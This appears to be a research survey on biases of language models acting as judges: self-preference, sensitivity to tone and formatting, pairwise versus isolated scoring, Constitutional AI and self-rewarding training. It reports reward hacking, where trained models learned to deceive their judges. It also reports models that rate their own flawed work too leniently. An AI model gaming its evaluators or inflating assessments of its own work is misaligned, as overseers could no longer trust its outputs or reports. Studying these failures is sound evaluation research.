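If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows four of the models, along with two other measures from the same judgments.

| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Own score minus other judges' score | Rival answers ranked below its own |
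|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, even though it scored them 0.75 points lower. Scores alone can miss this, because a strict judge can mark down every answer, including its own, and still put its own near the top. Ranks remove the effect of this strictness, since each judge ranks all eight answers.

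The share of rivals beaten can mislead too. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked most other answers above its own, but it still placed its own answers higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, and the other judges also rated them best, with an average rank of about 2.0. It could therefore move itself up by at most about one place. Its bias of 0.97 is almost that maximum, so it may look small only because Claude Opus 5 had so little room to move up.

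The rankings don't show whether a model or the other judges were right about its answers, and doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the researchers reported these results. A model that values thorough medical advice may both write it and rank it highly. It would then disagree with the other judges even if it gave its own answers no special treatment. The written criteria didn't cause the bias, since it averaged 1.26 places when judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without them.

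#### When there is no writing to recognise

To remove the influence of writing style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences, none of which the models had written. Each model picked 20 sentences, 30 times over. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

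The models then rated the selections one at a time, without knowing who had made them. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, judges rated their own selections an average of just 0.003 points higher on a seven-point scale. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores, and including them raises it to 0.18. These results fit the idea that judges respond to how a text is written, but the experiment also differed from most of the others in using isolated ratings and a very subjective task.

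### One output on its own

When a model judges its own output alone, there is no competing output, but the model may still see the conversation in which it wrote the one it is judging. *Self-Attribution Bias* by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that this made a large difference. Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The researchers then ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked.

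The model rated its patch in one of three contexts. In the first, it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In the second, it wrote the patch, and the user asked for a rating in the next message. In the third, the user pasted the patch into a new conversation.

The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for GPT-5's ratings of its own patches.

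| Context | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1% |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 8% |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 11% |

All three rows had the same judge, kind of work and isolated format, so "judging in isolation" is an incomplete description without the context. DeepSeek's proof-writing model had a similar weakness. It tended to approve its own proofs when it graded them in the same reply.

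The fall in AUROC also shows that the extra leniency was uneven, because raising every patch's rating by the same amount would not have changed their order. GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones, which made the two groups harder to tell apart and the ratings less useful for catching its own mistakes.

The bias depended on who actually wrote the patches as well as on the layout of the conversation. When the researchers placed GPT-5's patches in the conversation as if Claude Sonnet 4 had written them, Claude's ratings still had an AUROC of 0.99. A developer who tested a judge only on other models' work could therefore miss the problem. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more about the security risks of its own code didn't consistently reduce the bias.

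#### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues found that merely telling a judge who had written a patch had little effect on its risk ratings. They showed judges insecure patches in new conversations and attributed them to the judge, to another model, or to no one. Each judge's average ratings usually stayed within 0.5 points of each other across these conditions, on a ten-point scale.

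Chae and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They presented the same story selections as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. They had matched the selections so that each judge had previously given similar scores to its own and the other model's. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
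|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the rating by about 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Most raised the ratings of work labelled as their own and lowered those of work labelled as another model's, but Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first and GPT-5.5 only the second.

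The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and 0.5 points is 5% of the range of a 0-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because the conversation had a much larger effect. The task may also matter, because a judge can look for security flaws in code but has no similar check on whether a story idea is original. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall ratings by only 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12.

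### A draft and its revision

A model that revises its work might favour its first draft, or it might favour the new version because it is newer. In an experiment by Guey and Bougault, models could accept or refuse a proven correction, and they showed no sign of favouring their own drafts. Across 85 drafts from four mid-range models, the model that had written the draft refused the correction 15.3% of the time, and a different model in a new conversation refused it 20.4% of the time. The gap of 5.1 points had a margin of error of about 8 points, so the study can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

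Comparing different models also makes the result harder to interpret. The four models each refused between 14% and 18% of corrections to their own drafts, while the outside judges refused between 9% and 44%. A model could therefore seem to accept corrections readily just because the researchers had paired it with an outside judge that refused many. A cleaner test would show the same model its own draft both in the original conversation and in a new one.

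In 38 of the 39 cases where a model refused a correction to its own work, it objected to a specific flaw in the correction, such as an added name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the other case, it simply preferred the original. A model's explanation may not reveal why it made a decision, but another judge could check these 38 objections.

A model may accept a correction that it would never have thought of making itself. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Tsui and colleagues (2025) on a "self-correction blind spot", in which models correct errors from an outside source but not identical errors in their own output. This is compatible with the results on accepting corrections, because in that experiment someone else had already found the error and written the fix.

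Guey and Bougault also cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that repeated self-refinement amplified models' bias towards their own output in translation, constrained writing and reasoning. If a model becomes more lenient with each round, its scores can rise while the quality stays the same. For example, a text of quality 5 could score 6 in one round and 7 in the next. The model might then approve a text that still needed work.

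The word "revised" might itself sway the judge. In an early trial by Guey and Bougault, judges accepted 44.3% of the corrections when the drafts were described as "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% when the same drafts were described as another model's. But this trial varied the stated author, not which version was supposedly newer. Researchers could test the effect of newness by showing a judge two versions of a text, calling one the draft and the other the revision, and then swapping the labels. If the judge preferred whichever version was called the revision, it would be favouring newness over quality.

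### Two attempts by the same model

If a model is equally lenient towards all its own work, that leniency should not affect its choice between two of its own attempts. None of the experiments above tests this directly, because they compare the model's work with another author's, vary the context or label of a single output, or offer a correction to a draft.

The ratings of software patches offer some indirect evidence. In new conversations, GPT-5 rated its own working patches above its broken ones in 99% of pairs, so any leniency must have been nearly equal for both. In the conversations where it had written the patches, the leniency was unequal and did not cancel out. But these pairs mostly combined patches for different bugs, while a model choosing between its attempts compares solutions to the same problem. Recognition is also linked to leniency, so a model that recognises one of its attempts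 more readily than another may rate that attempt more leniently.

A direct test could extend the swap that Roytburg and colleagues used. Researchers would collect correct and wrong answers to the same questions from the judge and from another model, matched so that the two models' answers were equally good. The judge would then compare a correct answer with a wrong one in all four combinations of authors. The table shows what the simple equation predicts if a correct answer has a quality of 6, a wrong one has 5, and the judge adds 2 points to its own work.

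| Author of the correct answer | Author of the wrong answer | Correct answer's score minus wrong answer's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The judge | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| Another model | Another model | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| The judge | Another model | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Another model | The judge | 6 − 7 = −1 |

If leniency cancels out, the judge should be equally accurate in the first two rows, more accurate in the third and less accurate in the fourth. If it does worse in the first row than in the second, a constant bonus cannot explain the difference. The judge might be more lenient towards its own mistakes than towards its own correct answers, or it might share the misunderstanding that produced the mistake. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by including other models' answers that contain the same mistake. Favouritism should disappear on those answers, while the misunderstanding would remain.

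### How well the remedies work

The table shows how much each remedy changed the measure used in its study. The studies used different measures, so these changes can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context (Khullar and colleagues) | AUROC of GPT-5's ratings of its own patches | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Hiding model names (Ansari and colleagues) | Average rank bias | 1.15 places | 1.24 places |
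| Rewriting both answers in one style (*Beyond the Surface*) | Extra preference of Llama-3.1-8B for itself | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Panel of five judges (Pombal and colleagues) | Overestimation ratio for GPT-5's programs | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Adjusting verdicts towards a consensus (Zhang and colleagues) | Self-ratings compared with other judges' ratings | −21% to +56% | −15% to +4% |

Using a fresh context is simple and removed nearly all of the ranking errors on patches. Its main drawback is that the system has to process the output again in a new conversation. But a fresh context removes only the bias that comes from the conversation. The judges in the medical study saw anonymous answers outside the conversations that had produced them, and they still favoured their own.

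Hiding names didn't reduce the bias in that study. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This is compatible with the effect of labels in the story experiment, because "your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, while a model may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" with itself. So it makes sense to leave phrases like "your answer" out of a judging prompt, but this won't stop a judge from responding to a familiar style.

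*Beyond the Surface* dealt with the style itself by having a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style before the judge compared them. This also cut the bias of the larger Llama-3.1-70B, from 3.3 points to 1.4. However, rewriting adds a step in which another model could change the content, and it would be hard to apply when the judge also has to assess the wording.

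#### Panels of judges

A panel makes it harder for one model's favouritism to decide the result. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different companies, including the model whose work they were judging. On programming problems, this significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where most of the ratios were already close to 1, the reduction was not statistically significant for any single model.

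The panel's ratio of 4.2 for GPT-5's programs shows that the other judges also overlooked failures in them unusually often. Like the panels Hossain and colleagues tested, the five judges tended to make the same errors, even on tests that every program had failed.

Zhang and colleagues used the agreement between judges differently. They trained a small neural network to adjust how much each comparison changes a model's rating, so that the judges' ratings would move closer together. The network takes into account how similar each answer is to the one the judge would have written. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, although the training used no human ratings. The gain was largest for weak judges, and the researchers warn that an unusually accurate judge may get slightly worse when the method moves its ratings towards the others'. A bias shared by most of the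 judges, such as favouring long answers, will remain in the consensus.

#### More reasoning

The evidence that reasoning reduces this bias is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did so even less often. But Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit once they compared the judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers. For GPT-5 on IFEval, the overestimation ratio was 1.7 with low reasoning effort, 1.5 with medium and 1.6 with high, all with wide margins of error. Reasoning may help a judge find mistakes in any model's work without reducing its preference for its own.

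## Whether style and optimisation can sway the judge

A judge may also favour an answer for properties unrelated to who wrote it, such as a confident tone or neat formatting. Such a property is a distractor feature if the judge's instructions are to assess something else.

Comparison can magnify the effect of an irrelevant feature when two answers are equally good by the stated criterion, because the judge can only choose between them on their other differences. Suppose both answers deserve 6 out of 10, and the judge adds 0.3 points to one for its confident tone. Both get a 6 if the judge scores them separately in whole numbers, but the confident one wins every time if it has to choose. The bias is equally small in both formats, though, and does little harm when the answers differ in quality. If the confident answer deserved only 5, it would total 5.3 and lose either way.

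Comparison would be more dangerous if it made the bias itself larger. If seeing the answers together raised the bonus from 0.3 points to 1.5, the confident answer would win 6.5 to 6 despite being worse. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need pairs in which one answer really is worse.

### Confident, wordy and flattering rewrites

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested both formats on four open models. Their first experiment used 400 requests, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then rewrote it to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. In one answer about Arctic weather, the confident version included "expect brutal winters", and the flattering one opened with "What an excellent observation". The judges had to judge only the formatting rules,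 so the right verdict was a tie.

The second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from six older chatbots. The judge first chose between two answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, keeping its facts and mistakes. One answer wrongly stated that 15 people had boarded a bus, and the confident version called this "indisputable". The researchers counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

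| Judge | Ties on matched answers, isolated | Ties on matched answers, comparative | Flips, isolated | Flips, comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with 9% of scores given one at a time. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

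The rewrites sometimes changed more than tone. The request about the Arctic required more than five capitalised words, and the confident answer had 22 while the plain one had 9. Both followed the rule, but a judge might think one followed it more clearly than the other. The study also reports no control using neutral paraphrases, so some flips may reflect sensitivity to any change of wording.

### Robust or merely coarse

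A judge that gave every answer a 5 would tie every matched pair and never flip, but it would be useless. High tie rates and low flip rates can't show that isolated scores are robust, because the scores might be too coarse to register a difference.

Coarse scores probably played a part. Tripathi and colleagues say they used probability-weighted average scores, which would almost never be exactly equal. The high tie rates therefore suggest that they rounded the scores, which would hide a small bonus for tone. A flip also required the losing answer to overtake its rival, so a rewrite that only produced a tie didn't count.

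The experiment with degraded answers is more informative. GPT-4 wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules, and a confident version of each. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B then had to rank an answer that followed every rule above a faulty one. A judge whose only flaw was coarse scoring would often fail by giving both answers the same score.

When both answers were plain, the judges usually ranked them correctly in either format, especially if the faulty answer broke several rules. When the faulty answer sounded confident, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while isolated scoring stayed about as accurate as before. The isolated scores were therefore fine-grained enough to reflect a broken rule even when the answer sounded confident. A small constant bonus for confident tone can't explain why comparison failed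 on the same answers, so seeing them together seems to have made the judges give tone more weight.

This result covers only one distractor and fairly obvious faults. When the differences are subtler, the coarseness of isolated scores matters more. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that adjusted a model to emphasise certain values in its answers. Comparisons detected the change, with win rates of 55% to 65%, but isolated scores from 0 to 10 were almost unrelated to the strength of the adjustment. Isolated scores can also hide large differences. Among the pairs to which GPT-5 had given tied scores in Landesberg's study, its direct comparisons were right 66% of the time when the reference labels differed slightly and 94% when they differed a lot.

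Stable scores can still be wrong. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots in each format, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked ones sound more confident. These chatbots climbed sharply in the comparative ranking and moved less in the isolated one. But the isolated ranking had started with GPT-4 in the bottom three, which is hard to defend because the other chatbots included Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model.

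### Answers that look better than they are

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested AI judges on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but fails to follow the request. In one pair, the request was for a single example of artificial intelligence. One answer described a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, while the other listed self-driving cars, voice assistants, fraud detection and more. GPT-3.5 chose the list for its breadth. The researchers also compared the AI judges with 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people, including when it used PRePair, the researchers' proposed remedy.

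| Judge | Adversarial: isolated | Adversarial: comparative | Adversarial: PRePair | Ordinary: isolated | Ordinary: comparative | Ordinary: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

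On adversarial pairs, all four judges were more accurate when judging outputs one at a time than when comparing them, but the gap shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points (six of 319 pairs) for GPT-4o. The table leaves out Llama-3.1-8B because the paper reports 61.44% as its isolated accuracy in one place and as its comparative accuracy in another.

On ordinary pairs, comparison led by 5 to 17 points. Ties may explain some of this lead, because the judges that scored one output at a time gave whole-number scores. Jeong and colleagues also tested 358 ordinary pairs on which people always had a preference, and averaged each judge's possible scores, weighted by probability. Comparison still led, by 4 to 12 points.

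#### Reasoning about each answer alone

Jeong and colleagues read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's faults and chosen it anyway. It had found the problem but given it too little weight. PRePair tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. The judge explains how good the first answer is, without seeing the second.
2. It does the same for the second answer, without seeing the first.
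3. It reads both answers and both explanations, and chooses one.

This takes three calls to the model instead of one, although a system can reuse each explanation when an answer meets several rivals.

For GPT-4o-mini, the benefit seems to come from hiding the rival answer. When the model could see both answers while it explained each one, it was right on 68.7% of adversarial pairs, barely more than with ordinary comparison. When it explained each answer without seeing the other, it was right on 78.1%. Asking it to reason step by step about both answers lowered its accuracy to 63.0%. Hiding the rival answer made no difference for GPT-4o.

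A larger test also found that PRePair mainly helps weaker judges. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried 15 ways of comparing answers, using 25 open models as judges. PRePair had the highest average accuracy, at 67.9%, against 66.2% for a plain comparison. It raised accuracy on adversarial pairs from 53.5% to 61.8%, but lowered it from 66.0% to 63.8% on summaries written to detailed instructions. When the methods were ranked by their best result with any model, PRePair came seventh.

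### Newer judges

The judges in both format studies are now outdated, and none is a reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). No published study appears to have repeated either test on text, in both formats, with 2026 reasoning models.

The nearest equivalent concerns speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found that judges consistently preferred louder clips when comparing them, but their isolated scores often barely changed with volume. One judge's isolated scores hardly changed when the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, but in comparisons it chose the padded clip only 7% of the time.

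Other recent studies test text but use only comparison. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, gave AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, four of the five AI judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who judged the same pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average, although formatting can make text easier to read.

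Evidence is mixed on whether judges prefer longer answers. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of +0.40 towards padded answers, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and leading models from early 2026. But Soumik compared an answer with a longer version of itself, while the larger study used natural answers, which also differ in quality. A judge could therefore prefer padding when all else is equal and still show little overall preference for length.

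Strong judges can often resist style when one answer contains a real error. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted a subtle error in one answer of each pair, then either polished both answers or padded the faulty one to about twice its length. A judge succeeded only if it chose correctly both before and after the change. On the full set, most of the seven judges succeeded more than 90% of the time under most conditions. On 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the best and worst judges differed by 74 points on padding, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust. The choice of judge therefore matters, although selecting pairs by the judges' own errors exaggerates the gaps between them.

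Reasoning also seems to help, though it doesn't protect a judge completely. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to several biases than models that don't reason at length. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that inserting irrelevant sentences into answers reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 18% on one set of human preferences, although it changed accuracy on factual questions by no more than 4%.

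Some apparent effects of style may be the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, made nine kinds of change to the answers or the prompt, such as adding an invented majority opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded correctly 74% of the time. But when it saw an unchanged pair twice, it repeated its verdict only 81% of the time.

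A model's own attempts usually share a style, so accidental effects of style should be smaller when it chooses between them than in these experiments. Revision is riskier, because a new version may be longer and more polished without being more accurate.

### When there is no rival

Judging answers one at a time has the opposite weakness, since an answer that says nothing useful may look adequate on its own. Suppose someone asks which train to take from Leeds to York. A fluent answer about checking the timetable and arriving early might score 8 out of 10 alone. A judge comparing it with an answer that names a train would easily see that it doesn't name one.

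Current judges can be very generous when they score answers one at a time. In *UXBench* (2026), a test of how useful AI assistants are, Gemini judges rated almost all models' answers "Good", often more than 90% of them. Such scores can't separate a useful answer from one that merely reads well. GPT-5.2 gave much lower scores to most models from other companies, so the generosity depended on the judge as well as the format. Comparing answers forced the judges to separate them, but it didn't make the judges neutral. GPT-5.2 still chose answers from two GPT models over those of strong rivals 76% to 83% of the time.

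### When a model trains against the judge

In most of these experiments, researchers chose a style in advance and measured its effect. Training instead searches for whatever the judge rewards. Suppose one answer in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that earns 5 undeserved points. This adds only 0.005 points to the average score, so a test on typical answers would miss it. But after enough reinforcement learning, the phrase might appear in nearly every answer.

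In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B score answers from 0 to 9 and used its scores as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller judges, which scored answers one at a time, to reproduce those scores. They then trained other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to earn high scores from the smaller judges.

With judges that gave a score immediately, the trained models' scores kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's marks for their answers began to fall. With judges that reasoned first, GPT-OSS-120B's marks rose too, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B as well. The two kinds of judge had differed much less on a fixed set of answers, so that test had not predicted what would happen in training.

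Answers built to deceive a judge can succeed in either format, even against a strong model. Llama-3.1-8B had trained only on scores for single answers, yet it won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing test with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with judges that compared answers, it again outscored various leading models, which is hard to explain by better writing alone.

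Training can also remove the protection that coarse scores provide. Liu and colleagues used probability-weighted averages instead of whole-number scores. Their training method then measures each answer against a group of eight answers to the same request:

training signal = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If seven answers score 7.0 and a more confident one scores 7.2, the confident answer's signal is about 2.6. It would be the same if that answer had scored 9.0, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. When answers are otherwise equal, a slight preference for tone can therefore count as much as a large difference in quality. Scores given one at a time and used in this way have the same weakness as comparisons between nearly equal answers.

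A judge that compares answers might catch a trick while only some answers use it, because it can see how they differ from an honest answer. Once training has spread the trick to every answer, that advantage disappears. Including an answer from another source would give the judge an honest answer to compare against, but this does not always work. GPT-4.1 had Gemini's answers to compare with and was still deceived.

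## Feedback from a constitution and self-reward in training

Training a model against an AI judge can turn a small bias in the judge into a consistent pattern in the model's outputs, but developers often do it to save money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. Much of this work builds on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges replies one at a time in the first stage and compares them in the second.

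### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, and wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm for each stage of training.

#### Critique and revision

Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour plays loud music at night. What should I do?" The first stage works as follows:

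1. The model drafts a reply: "Play even louder music at six in the morning."
2. The system picks a principle at random and asks the model how its reply is harmful. The model answers that this would escalate the quarrel and wake other people.
3. The system asks for a rewrite without the harm. The model writes: "Tell your neighbour which hours are a problem, and ask them to turn it down."
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3, drawing a new principle each time, for four rounds in total.
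5. The researchers train a base model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful replies.

This is isolated judging without a score or pass mark. The request is worded as if the reply has faults, and the system keeps every revision, so the model never has to decide whether a reply is good enough. In one published example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision already advised against theft and suggested food banks, and the model called it perfect in the second critique, but two more rounds followed. In the last critique, the model objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned any.

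Bai and colleagues used preference models trained on human comparisons to measure the effect of repeated revision. Harmlessness scores rose with every round, but helpfulness scores fell.

The researchers also tried skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. Critiques raised the harmlessness scores of small models but made almost no difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the instruction to remove harm. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, though an inaccurate critique doesn't reliably explain why a revision is better.

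#### Comparing two replies

In the second stage, the model from the first stage writes two replies to the same request. In the noisy neighbour example, reply A might be "Talk to them, and contact the council if nothing changes", and reply B might be "Bang on the wall until they stop." A separate feedback model, usually a base language model, reads both replies and a principle for choosing the less harmful one.

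As with P(True), the researchers then read off the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)". If these are 0.72 and 0.08, they rescale them to add up to 1:

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90

The training data therefore records a 90% chance that A is better. The researchers collected 182,831 such comparisons and added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They trained a preference model on both sets and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

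Recording probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner. The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain why, because each probability corresponds to a particular gap between the two scores:

gap = ln(probability that A is better / probability that B is better)

| Recorded chance that A is better | Matching gap in score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
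| 99% | 4.6 |

If a comparison records only which reply won, training treats the winner as having a 100% chance of being preferred. No finite gap between the two replies' scores can produce that probability, so training pushes the scores apart even if the replies are almost equally good.

The researchers also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. It usually stated which reply was better in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% improved them further. Without a limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme replies. The narrow limit caps the matching gap at 0.4, but it turns most labels into 60% or 40%, so they still show which reply was preferred but little about how strongly.

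#### Results

Crowdworkers who compared the assistants in conversation judged the one from the second stage less harmful than both the one from the first stage alone and assistants trained on human labels for harm. It was also rarely evasive, and usually explained why it objected to a request. The second stage started from the first stage's model and added reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that comparison works better than critique.

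With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards users who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. When two replies were about equally harmless, a phrase like this might lead the judge to prefer the reply containing it, and training would then make the phrase more common. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

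Anthropic still uses a constitution to rank responses for training, but a model can rank them either by comparing them or by scoring each one separately.

### Direct scores during training

Lee and colleagues tested a simpler way to use AI feedback. In the standard method, a judge compares pairs of replies in both orders, and the researchers train a reward model (also called a preference model) on the averaged verdicts. In their direct method, the judge rates each new reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each and rescaled to between −1 and 1.

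In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, both methods used the same small Google model, PaLM 2 XS, as the judge. People preferred the summaries from direct scoring to those of the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard method. When they compared the two methods' summaries side by side, they preferred those from direct scoring 60% of the time. Direct scoring also improved a model's replies in helpful conversations when the judge was an exact copy of the starting model.

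These results seem to favour judging outputs one at a time, but the two methods differ in more than format. The table shows the win rates for summaries against the starting model.

| How the judgments become rewards | Comparisons | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model learns from them first | 68% | Not tested |
| The judge assesses each new reply | Not tested | 74% |

A reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge. It also learns from replies that the starting model wrote, so it becomes less reliable as training changes how the model writes. Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage of direct scoring to avoiding these two problems, not to the format. Isolating the effect of the format would require at least one of the missing tests, such as training a reward model on separate scores.

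The judge may also have been too weak to compare summaries well. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of pairs, while the largest PaLM 2 model agreed on 78.0%. Small models were also more sensitive to the order in which the summaries were shown. When the largest model made the comparisons, the standard method's win rate was 71%.

Although the training data came from comparisons, the researchers tested harmlessness by having people rate each reply separately, because many replies were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. People rated 88% of replies harmless after training with AI comparisons, 76% after training with human comparisons and 64% before either kind of training.

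#### Choosing which pairs to compare

A judge's comparisons are less reliable when two replies are close in quality. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the open model Llama 3.3 70B labeled pairs of summaries less accurately when the people who had already compared them had been less confident.

They therefore prompted a model to write one good reply and one bad reply, which gave them some pairs whose order they could assume in advance. They trained a reward model on these easy pairs first, then on pairs that mixed a prompted reply with an ordinary one, and finally on pairs of ordinary replies, the only pairs that needed a judge.

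For the small model Gemma 2B, GPT-4o judged the resulting replies more harmless than the untrained model's 92% of the time. The figure was 83% for standard AI feedback and 79% for the researchers' version of Constitutional AI. All three methods used comparisons and the same number of pairs, so the choice of pairs can matter a great deal even when the format is the same.

### Models that reward themselves

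A model can also supply the rewards for its own training, and continue to do so as it changes. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tested this with Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on human examples of good replies and on examples of how to score replies. Each later round worked as follows:

1. The model writes four replies to a new request.
2. It scores each reply on its own, three times, and the system averages the scores. The prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
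3. The system pairs the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one, and discards the pair if their scores are equal.
4. Direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model, makes the model more likely to write the better reply and less likely to write the worse one.

The judge scores each reply separately, but the training uses only the order of the scores. For example, if the average scores are 4.3, 4.0, 4.0 and 3.7, the model learns to prefer the first reply to the last. It would learn the same thing if the judge had scored every reply one point lower.

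On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4% after two rounds of self-reward. The model also became a slightly better judge. It agreed with people about which of two replies was better 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%.

However, its top score remained weak evidence of quality. Of the replies it gave a 5 at the start, 41.5% were the ones people had ranked best for their request. At the end, the figure was 43.2%. About 35% of all the replies in the test were ranked best, so choosing a reply with a 5 was only slightly better than choosing at random.

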